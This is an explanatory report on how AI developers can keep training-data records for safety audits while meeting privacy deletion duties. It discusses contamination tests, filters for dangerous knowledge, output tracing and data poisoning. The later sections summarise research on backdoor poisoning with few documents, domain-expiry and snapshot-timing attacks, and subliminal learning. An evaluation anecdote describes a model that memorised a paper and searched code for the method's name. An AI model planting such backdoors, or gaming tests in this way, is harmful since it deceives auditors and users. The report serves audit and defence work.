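# Keeping Training Data Records for AI Safety Audits While Honoring Deletion Duties

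## Training data records and the conflict with deletion

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, called its training set, most of which usually comes from the public web. Developers, the companies and research institutes that build the models, keep some record of what the training set contains, and safety auditors rely on that record. An auditor may want to know whether a high test score reflects ability or leaked questions, whether somebody planted data to change the model's behavior, or where the model acquired dangerous knowledge.

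Privacy law can conflict with keeping training data records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can in many situations require an organisation to erase data about them, and court orders and settlements sometimes force deletion too. The model normally stays in use because developers have no easy way to remove personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, lists this among the main consequences of collecting web pages for AI in a draft titled *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which it released for consultation in July 2026.

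A provenance record is any retained record of where training data came from, what the developer did to it and which model it trained. Specialists often distinguish between lineage, which covers what happened to the data, and provenance, which, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term, also covers origin, ownership, custody and rights. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) notes that people often confuse the two terms. Here, "provenance record" includes both, because auditors need both.

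"Provenance" is also a popular term for the watermarks and signed metadata that mark a picture or an article as AI-generated. Those labels are attached to a model's output, whereas a provenance record describes the model's training data and stays with the developer. The labels are relevant to training data only when a developer uses them to keep AI-written pages out of its next training set.

Suppose a developer has a training set of one billion documents. Document P is a forum post that names a person and their illness. Document Q is a copy of a question from a test that researchers use to measure models. Document R is a page that an attacker planted on the web to influence future models, and it also names a real person. After training, the people named in P and R ask the developer to erase their data. Nobody suspects that R was planted until a year later.

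### From web page to model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a family of open models, in enough detail to follow a document through the process. The institute began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public web archive, containing 252.6 billion documents in all. At this point a developer can record each page's address, the crawl date and whether the site's robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may not visit, allowed the visit.

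Developers need the stored address of each page to apply a site's newer robots.txt restrictions to data they collected earlier. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013. According to *Apertus* (2025), this removed about 8% of their English tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) and 4% of the multilingual ones. In the follow-up, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers noted that this kind of filtering was not available for some image collections, which came without the address of the original page.

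Next, the developer removes page code and discards most of what it collected. The Olmo filters targeted spam, adult sites, repetitive text and pages not in English, among other things, and left 38.8 billion documents, about 15% of the original number. Some filters are meant to protect privacy. The Apertus developers searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with markers. This search would leave P unchanged, because a name next to an illness has no fixed format to match.

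Some other filters, like the classifier in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), look for forbidden content. Others look for test questions. The rule in *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) drops any document that shares a run of 13 consecutive text units with a test item, and it removed 2.3 million documents. The rule would catch Q if Q's test is on the developer's list and whoever copied the question didn't change the wording. Each of these filters can leave a score or verdict for every document, or only a total.

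Deduplication removes copies. The Olmo team compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a document's text, and cut the pool from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion documents. A looser search for near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion, and a pass over repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. The team kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. If three sites had republished P, the surviving entry might point to a site that the person in P has never heard of. The number of copies is also lost unless someone records it, and in R's case that number might have been a clue.

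The next step is mixing, which means choosing how much of each kind of text to train the model on. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades and repeated the best text up to seven times. Their final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. The records from this step are topic labels, quality scores and repeat counts.

Pretraining is the long main run over this mix. Its records can include the exact order in which the model read the documents and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. The order is useful because a document can be in the training set without the model ever reading it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on 400 billion tokens from a set of 450 billion, so about one document in nine went unread. The order also makes deletion difficult during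 training. The Apertus 1.5 developers froze the list of datasets before each stage because any change would have shifted the sampling plan and silently repeated or skipped documents.

The last stage is fine-tuning on much smaller sets, such as example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with checkable results. By this point, much of the data is machine-written. For a stage just before fine-tuning, the Olmo team had another model rewrite Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions, which produced a pool of 370 million documents. A rewritten post may share neither wording nor fingerprint with the original, so a developer who wants to find it again has to record which post it came from.

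### Four levels of record

All these traces fall into four levels of detail.

Level 1 describes the dataset as a whole. An appendix to *IndustryLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for industrial procurement, reports roughly 25 billion tokens of filtered web text and 60 billion of general text. It also lists missing details, including the cutoff date, the language mix and the names of the general collections. Listing these gaps is useful, but an auditor could not use the appendix to look up an individual document.

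Level 2 lists sources and dates. The public inventory for Apertus 1.5 gives the version and licence of each source. For pages that a developer scrapes itself, the EDPB considers it good practice to publish domain names and page addresses in searchable form, with the date or period of collection. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a minimum pretraining record of sources, collection methods, licences, filtering policies and dataset versions. This record amounts to levels 1 and 2 and would not show whether Q was in the set.

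Level 3 holds fingerprints, labels and processing history for each document. For example, *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026), a paper on search models, kept all 1.4 billion text pairs it collected and gave each one a quality flag, a hash-based duplicate marker and a relevance score. It filtered the pairs only at training time, which left 665 million. Anyone can see afterwards which pairs failed and why.

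Level 4 is the content itself. Donaghy and colleagues released all 332.2 million documents behind their model. Storage is hardly an obstacle for text. The 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo pool came to 36.5 trillion bytes, or just under 4 kilobytes each. At that size, the imaginary developer's billion documents would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

| Level | What the developer keeps | What it shows about P, Q and R |
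|---|---|---|
| 1 | A description of the dataset | Nothing about any of them |
| 2 | Sources and dates | The sites they came from and when, perhaps the exact addresses |
| 3 | Fingerprints, labels and processing history per document | That P probably carries a health label, that Q slipped past the test-question filter, when the model read R |
| 4 | The content | The full text of all three |

Even level 4 can mislead if the processing history is poor. Ettinger and colleagues call their released mixes "reconstructions" of the data that the training runs sampled. *SwaFlow* (2026) used the same public data and found passages in the web portion marked for removal, with no instructions for applying the marks. It kept those passages. The marks affect 14.3% of the documents but only 1.63% of the text, so two models labeled with the same dataset can have trained on slightly different text.

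### The conflict, premise by premise

The difficulty can be put as an argument.

1. Safety audits look backward, sometimes years after training.
2. Some of them need detailed records, at level 3 or 4.
3. Detailed records can themselves be personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person.
4. Deletion duties apply to personal data in records as they do elsewhere.

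It follows that a developer who honours every deletion duty will sometimes destroy what a later audit needs.

Audits examine past training because problems show up late. A filter for test questions catches only the tests that someone thought to list. Donaghy and colleagues observe that some slants in a model are very hard to detect until someone examines the particular subject. An attacker has every reason to hide R. The premise that problems show up late seems safe, and the later sections mostly assume it.

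How much detail an audit needs is a more open question, which the sections on leaked test questions, dangerous knowledge and poisoned data discuss case by case. Replay needs the most detail. Donaghy and colleagues built their training run so that an outsider with the exact documents can repeat any single step and check that the result matches the published one bit for bit. A typical step covered 4.7 million tokens, or roughly 3,500 documents, so erasing one document would spoil the check for all the others in its step. This was a research demonstration with a small model, and it used about five times as much computation as ordinary training. Simpler audits can need the text too. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs back to its training data by searching trillions of tokens, which is impossible for text that has been deleted.

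The level 4 record of P is clearly personal data, but the status of records at lower levels is less certain. The EDPB counts information as personal data even if it identifies someone only indirectly, by any means reasonably likely to be used. A page address containing a username could qualify, which would bring even a level 2 list within the law. If the developer erases P's text but keeps its address next to a health label in a level 3 entry, the record still contains the most sensitive fact about the person. The sections on documentation and on hashes cover how much a developer must remove from a record before it stops being personal data, and whether what remains is still useful to an auditor.

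The main legal question is how far deletion duties reach. One section covers what the law requires developers to erase, and another covers grounds for keeping data. P looks like a strong case for erasure, since the EDPB wants developers to delete health data from their datasets when the person makes a plausible request. But as *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) notes, the GDPR's article on erasure does not specify how deep a deletion must go, which leaves room for argument about labels and logs.

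Privacy law also requires some records. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, says that developers who scrape the web must retain domain names and page addresses so that people can learn where data about them came from. It also recommends keeping some metadata to make a person's data easier to find. A developer who kept no records would have trouble finding P to erase it.

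The conflict affects the three documents differently. Q names nobody, so privacy law doesn't stop the developer from keeping a full record of it. P's owner has a strong claim to erasure, and a safety auditor will rarely want P for its own sake. R is the hard case, because the erasure request is genuine and the page is evidence. Treating documents like R differently from documents like P would remove most of the problem, but developers can't tell them apart when the requests arrive, because R looks like any other page with a name on it for another year.

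That is why some proposals keep all four premises and change the form of the record or who holds it. A developer can publish a cryptographic commitment or give the records to an outside body that answers auditors' questions. A commitment is a value that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The sections on commitments and on escrow and custody examine whether either method would still let an auditor identify R after the developer has erased it.

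## Auditing for leaked test questions and dangerous knowledge

An auditor who suspects contamination, meaning that test questions or answers got into the training data, has a fixed list of test questions to look for. No such list exists for an auditor who wants to know where a model learned something dangerous, because the source could be a journal article, a forum thread or a lecture transcript, in wording that nobody can predict.

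Anyone can fingerprint a known test question and look for a match among the stored fingerprints, even after the developer has deleted the training text. Dangerous material in general has no fixed wording to fingerprint, so someone has to read each document or run a classifier on it. Once the text is deleted, an auditor can only consult the results of whichever classifier the developer used at the time.

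### How much leaked questions raise scores

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an idea of the worst case. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus six complete tests, repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, while the clean copy averaged 42.5%.

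Accidental leaks usually have smaller effects than deliberate ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026) measured them in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* by comparing each model's accuracy on original questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. A model that memorized the originals instead of learning the skill should do worse on the rewordings. They first tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found an average gap of 18.7 percentage points after correcting for the difficulty of the rewordings. Among 47 publicly released models, most gaps were too small to detect, and the largest was 16.4 points, for one model on a test of school mathematics. Ranking the 47 models by the reworded questions instead of the originals moved no model by more than three places.

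That is reassuring for people who use leaderboards to choose a model, although the models in question are several generations old. It is less reassuring for safety auditors, who often compare a score with a fixed threshold. If every model's score is ten points too high, that comparison is wrong even though the ranking is still right.

### Four ways to search for a known question

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) sorts contamination into exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a question bank. Auditors need more of the training data record to detect leaks that are further from exact copies.

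Exact matching compares a hash of the test question with the hashes of training documents, usually after standardizing spacing and capitalization. It needs only a level 3 record. But any other change to the text produces a completely different hash, so exact matching finds Q only if the page contains nothing else, not even a comment below the question. It works better on fine-tuning data, where each entry tends to hold a single problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in a fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3. The Olmo team had reported scores on that test and has since fixed the error.

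The standard method looks for runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, that appear in both the test questions and the training documents. The 13-unit rule in *MobileLLM-R2* follows this method. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a paper on machine-translated training text, used it to clean the English source documents for a training experiment. The software indexes every run of 8 to 13 units from the test questions and removes matching content from the documents. The Olmo 3 tool saves time by checking the training documents only at regular intervals. Ettinger and colleagues applied it to the later part of pretraining because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end.

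Developers often report only the number of documents they removed. *FLUX* (2026), for example, screened about 62 million documents against nine tests and found 243 contaminated ones, roughly four in a million. This level 1 record shows which tests the developer checked for, but an auditor can't use it to check the data against a new test.

Searching the text itself reveals much more. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the full training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for pieces of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The search looked for a run of 15 words from the middle of each problem and found it for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. The share was only 8% in a large collection of ordinary web text, so most of the exposure came from collections of mathematical material.

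Once auditors know which questions match, they can drop them and score the model again. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did this to check whether leaked questions explained the advantage of a new data filter. On one collection, it dropped 163 matching questions, and the filter's advantage rose from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points. Contamination that word matching can find therefore did not explain the advantage.

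A developer could still run an n-gram search after deleting a document if it first hashed every 13-word run in the text. A typical page of 4 kilobytes has about 650 words, or about 640 runs. At 8 bytes per hash, the fingerprints would take up more space than the page. Storing every tenth run cuts this to about half a kilobyte per page, or 500 gigabytes for the imaginary developer's billion documents. The search would still find any verbatim copy of 22 words or more, because a copy that long contains ten consecutive runs, one of which must be stored. This is a level 3 record, though a more detailed one than most developers keep. The section on hashes covers whether it still counts as personal data.

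Near-duplicate matching can find a text even after small changes. The usual method, MinHash, cuts each text into short overlapping pieces, hashes them and keeps a small set of the lowest values. The share of these values that two texts have in common estimates how much wording they share. A developer can store the values at level 3, but would need to store them for each passage instead of each page. If Q is a 50-word question on a 650-word page, the question and the whole page share at most 8% of their content, far below the common threshold of 80%.

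Paraphrase detection looks for the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For two programming tests, they then had a language model read the closest matches and judge whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found such training items for all the problems in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site.

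Standard filters would have missed nearly all of the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues found. When they ran several developers' published methods on these pairs, no single method caught more than 6.5%. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. A low removal count like the one in *FLUX* is therefore weak evidence that a training set is clean.

The word "contamination" may be too strong for some of this overlap. One of the MBPP problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers have written that function many times, and a model that learned it from their code has arguably just learned to program. But the scores still rise. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate the content of any given MBPP problem. They then fine-tuned three models on data that included artificial duplicates,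 at that rate, of half the questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the *other* half was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after clean training, even though the models had seen no version of those questions. In the Olmo model, part of this gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The effect also depends on the test, since reworded ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no benefit.

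Paraphrase detection needs level 4. A developer could keep the embeddings and delete the text, but embeddings only produce candidates. Even above a similarity of 0.8, 15% to 40% of pairs were not real duplicates, so someone has to read both texts. Translation causes the same difficulty because a translated question can raise scores without sharing any word sequence with the original, as *MultiSynt/MT* points out. If the developer made the translation, a level 3 note linking it to its source would be enough.

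Individual erasure requests probably do little damage to these searches, because whether a page names a particular person has little to do with whether it contains a test question. If hundreds of questions leaked, most of the evidence will survive. Deleting a whole collection can do much more damage. Without the mathematical collections, Anand's search of the OLMo 2 data would have lost most of its matches.

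### When a date is enough

Sometimes an auditor can skip the search because the training data is older than the test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. The result is informative only if the model has never seen the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen it, and the better of the two achieved 15% of the published method's gain.

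Newer models came out before Epoch finished its write-up, and their training data was recent enough that it probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score, but it derived its method from a partial copy of the published one and searched the starting code for the published method's name. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memorization. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that AI had become better at inventing training methods.

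A level 2 record can show that a model did not train on the paper if it covers every stage of training and its cutoff date is earlier than the paper. If the cutoff is later, the record shows only that the model could have trained on it. Owen and Bye had to infer from the models' behavior that they had done so, but a level 3 record with the paper's fingerprint could have confirmed it.

Dates can also mislead in the other direction. Anand used problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, as questions that models could not have seen, but notes that similar versions of several 2025 problems were online before the contest. Dates are also little help for comparing models on older tests. When Xiao and Cheng compared the release dates of 12 models and 11 tests, they found that nine of the tests had no earlier model to serve as a clean comparison.

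Training records don't cover leaks that happen during the test. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes "search-time contamination", in which an agent with web access finds the questions and answers online while taking the test. Epoch prevented this by cutting its agents off from the internet. If an agent has web access, the auditor needs a log of what it looked up.

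### Tests that need only the model

Some contamination tests don't use training records. If they were accurate, auditors could still find leaked questions after developers deleted whatever the law required.

The simplest approach is to give the model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can complete it. Anand gave seven open models the first 80% of each AIME problem, and they reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, pooled across models. On the 2026 problems, which are newer than every model in the study and so can't have been memorized, the rate was still 6.2%. AIME problems often end with a short, easily guessed request such as "Find m+n". When Anand gave the models only 40% or 60% of the text, these false alarms disappeared.

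The completion test also misses leaks. An earlier study that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. Another developer trained that model further, and the resulting model showed almost none of this recall. It may have kept the benefit of the leaked problems while losing the ability to recite them, though Anand says the evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

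Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, use a more indirect signal. They ask the model to predict a word in a document, first without and then with extracts from similar documents. The extracts usually help with unfamiliar text, because they show what kind of writing to expect, but they tend to make its predictions worse on memorized text. The method checks 16 positions in each of 100 documents, with and without the extracts, for a total of 3,200 questions.

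Across 11 open models with known training data, the new method scored a dataset from the training set higher than one outside it about 95% of the time. Older black-box tests did so between 56% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the new method detected 89% of the datasets that the models had trained on.

With those error rates, a third of the method's alarms could be false. If 100 of the 1,000 datasets an auditor checks were in the training set, the method would correctly flag 89 and wrongly flag 45. The unseen datasets in the experiment were also newer than the models, so some of the difference might reflect changes in writing over time. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

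Other methods have done poorly in independent checks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. One method compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen, and it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style. Another has to generate its own comparison set and usually had too little data to do so. In one of the experiments, the third gave high scores to everything, including the parts that the models had not trained on. All three methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which many companies don't reveal. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection can't yet replace transparent provenance.

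There is also a mathematical reason to be skeptical when such a test finds nothing. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many questions an auditor has to check to detect a leak. Let α be the share of the test that leaked, and let *e* be the average difference in score between seen and unseen questions, divided by the normal spread of scores for unseen ones. To detect the leak 80% of the time with 5% false alarms, an auditor needs roughly

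m ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

questions. Suppose *e* is 0.5. If a tenth of the test leaked, the auditor needs about 2,500 questions, which is more than many tests have. With a 500-question test, the smallest leak the auditor could reliably detect is about 22% of the questions. If Q is the only leaked question out of 500, the formula asks for six million. The formula is only a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found that it gave unreliable answers when it called for small samples. But the basic relationship holds: halving the share of leaked questions quadruples the number an auditor must check.

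Black-box tests can therefore raise suspicion about a whole dataset, but they are close to useless for a single question like Q, so an auditor needs the records.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Questioning the model works better for detecting dangerous knowledge than for detecting leaked test questions. A model that answers questions about a dangerous subject correctly has the knowledge, wherever it came from. Auditors then need training records to find the source and to check whether the developer's filters worked as the developer believes.

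*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public experiment on such filters. It tested whether a model would stay ignorant of certain risky biology if its training data left the subject out. The filter first picked out documents that contained at least two terms from a technical word list. A small language model then classified each of these documents as either about the risky subject or about ordinary biology. About 91.6% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. The whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

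O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list caught, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than guessing on one version of the biology test, and their general abilities showed no clear loss. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 more training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models still resisted this better than models with other safeguards, which in earlier studies had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

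The filter doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage well. A model with a search tool might find the same material online. The knowledge was also hard to measure, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. The researchers had to remove questions that models could answer without reading them.

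Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Ordinary abilities did not drop significantly.

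The classifier results are more useful to auditors. Chen and colleagues had no labeled examples of harmful documents, so they used language models to write both harmful and harmless ones, then tested several classifiers on them. A large model given written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no mistakes, and a smaller model with special training scored 0.94. Running the large model over all the training data would have cost too much, so they tried using it only to recheck documents the small one had flagged. The combined filter performed worse than the small classifier alone, and the model trained on its output knew slightly more about weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

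### What labels and logs can still show

Suppose the developer of the imaginary billion-document set ran a similar filter and later deleted the text, but kept a level 3 record. For each document, the record has a fingerprint, the number of listed terms found, the classifier's score if there was one, and the decision to keep or remove the document.

An auditor can use the log to check whether the filter ran on every source and whether the developer removed everything above the stated threshold. The auditor can also see how many documents fell just below the threshold and, if the log is linked to a level 2 list, which sites they came from. An auditor who has a copy of a dangerous document from elsewhere can use its fingerprint to check whether the same file was in the set and what the filter did with it. If the filter removed far fewer documents from one source than from similar ones, the auditor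 can start by looking at that source.

The log can't show whether the scores were right, because a harmful document with a wrongly low score looks like a harmless one. In the *Deep Ignorance* design, most documents never reach the classifier, so their entries would contain only a count of listed terms, and a dangerous text with none of those terms would have a count of zero. Anthropic's experience suggests that the classifier's published accuracy isn't enough to show that the scores were right either, since the large model was the better choice only on paper.

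Checking a sample of documents can reveal a filter's errors, but which errors it reveals depends on the sample. Chen and colleagues looked through some of the documents that their filter had flagged and found that it had flagged them correctly, which tests for false alarms. Estimating how much a filter missed requires reading documents that it kept, which is impossible once they have been deleted.

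A developer could keep the text of a random sample of documents, but dangerous documents are so rare that an auditor would learn little from a small sample. If an auditor reads 10,000 sampled documents and finds nothing harmful, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. A set of a billion documents could therefore still contain 300,000 harmful ones. A sample weighted towards high classifier scores and sensitive sources would be more efficient, but it would rely on the classifier whose mistakes the auditor is looking for.

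Deletion duties conflict more with audits for dangerous knowledge than with audits for leaked test questions. A scientific paper normally names its authors, so the documents that matter most to a dangerous-knowledge audit can contain personal data. The developer might also get a better classifier years later, and can only run it on text that still exists.

### Tracing an output back to its sources

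An auditor can start from something the model wrote and look for its source in the training data, instead of searching the data for a type of material. OLMoTrace, a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the answer. Liu and colleagues sorted the training text in advance, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds per answer across 3.2 billion documents.

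The matches don't prove that a document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. A common phrase may appear in hundreds of documents, and a model can learn a fact from text whose wording it never repeats. Small edits can also defeat the method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it performed much worse than a rival method, because each new name broke up the match and the remaining short pieces were common to many files.

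Influence estimates try to measure a document's causal effect directly, meaning how the model's prediction would change if that document had been missing from training. Retraining the model once for every document is infeasible, so researchers approximate this effect. For each document, they calculate its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the model's parameters during training. They do the same for the output they want to explain. The document gets a high score if the two gradients point in similar directions, after an adjustment for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction.

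In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether these scores pick out the right documents. They trained one small model on a full training set and another on the same set without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. Comparing their outputs showed which ones depended on the removed sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they often didn't contain the pattern or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of larger models, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 highest scores only 30% to 55% of the time.

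The other obstacle is computing time. *STRIDE* (2026), one of the faster methods, took 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens of training data. Olmo 3's training mix has more than 300 times as many tokens. Liu and colleagues consider ordinary influence functions impractical for training sets with trillions of tokens.

Both approaches need level 4, because OLMoTrace searches the text itself and influence methods run each document through the model to get its gradient. A developer could calculate compressed gradients before deleting the text and keep those, but the search would then return only the ID of a document that nobody can read. High-scoring documents are often only loosely related to the output, so without the text the auditor could not tell a real source from a coincidence.

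The table lists the lowest level of record sufficient to answer each audit question. The last column applies each audit question to Q, the page with a copied test question that the developer's filter missed.

| Audit question | Lowest sufficient level | Tried on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer filter for this test? | 1, if it lists the tests | Shows whether Q's test was on the list, but not that Q got through |
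| Is the training data older than the test? | 2 | Rules out a leak if all the data is older, otherwise leaves it open |
| Was this exact document in the set? | 3 | Finds Q only if the auditor has an identical copy of the page |
| Does the question appear word for word on any page? | 3 with n-gram hashes, otherwise 4 | Finds Q if the copied text is long enough |
| Does a slightly edited copy appear? | 3 with MinHash values for each passage, otherwise 4 | Finds Q if most of the wording is the same |
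| Does a paraphrase or translation appear? | 4 | Finds Q even in new words, if the reader or judge model recognizes it |
| Did the filter for dangerous text follow its own rules? | 3 | Shows that Q passed, as it should have |
| Did that filter miss anything? | 4 | Confirms that Q is harmless, which its score alone can't do |
| Which documents might explain this output? | 4 | May find Q if the model repeats its wording |

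## Auditing for poisoned data

Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase chosen by the attacker. An auditor may not know what to search for, as they would with leaked test questions or dangerous knowledge, because both the trigger and the behavior it causes can be unknown. The poisoned documents can also be few and look ordinary.

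### How few documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

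The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents at every model size, and 250 were enough for all of them. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack's success. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

In the imaginary developer's set of a billion documents, 250 poisoned documents are one in four million. An auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1 in 400 chance of seeing any of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to read about 12 million documents, and would still have to recognize a poisoned one.

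The experiment covered a fairly harmless behavior in models that are small by current standards, and Anthropic notes that larger models or more harmful behaviors might not follow the same pattern. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a more serious behavior. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on clean data to operate a computer. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens and the more effective kind of trigger, the largest model carried out the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. Some effect remained at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

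The constant-number rule fits other experiments less well. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data and found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. The effect of model size also varies. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was stronger in larger models, but in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favor one company over a competitor and found that larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning. An auditor can treat "a few hundred documents" as a plausible guess, but not as a minimum.

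### Pages that change between listing and download

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, usually of captioned images, and each user downloads the content separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that the content can change after the maintainer lists it. If a site's owner lets the domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put something else at the same address. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

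A dataset's maintainer can publish a hash, or fingerprint, of each file when listing it, so that users can detect and discard any download that has since changed. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, and six then added hashes. Three large datasets released after their paper first appeared did not include hashes.

The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a site resizing its pictures. A 2018 dataset had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded most of the images still available.

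Developers working with text often avoid this problem because archives like Common Crawl store the page itself. But a stored copy can be poisoned from the start. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit an article just before a snapshot. Even if volunteers undid the edit within minutes, it would stay in the snapshot, and the hash would still match. A level 2 record may be more useful than a hash here because Wikipedia's edit history is public, so an auditor who knows the article and the snapshot date can usually look up what the text was and whether editors removed it.

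Most websites have no such history. If an auditor visits R's address a year after training, the page may have changed or disappeared. An auditor who finds an old copy elsewhere needs R's level 3 fingerprint to check whether it is the version used in training.

### Data that looks unrelated to its effect

Even the full text may not be enough for an audit if another model wrote it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model, the student, on those numbers. The sequences contained no mention of cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favorite animal.

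Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur without a teacher and student built from the same model, which had at first seemed necessary, although the effect is much weaker. When both started as the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the comparison group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

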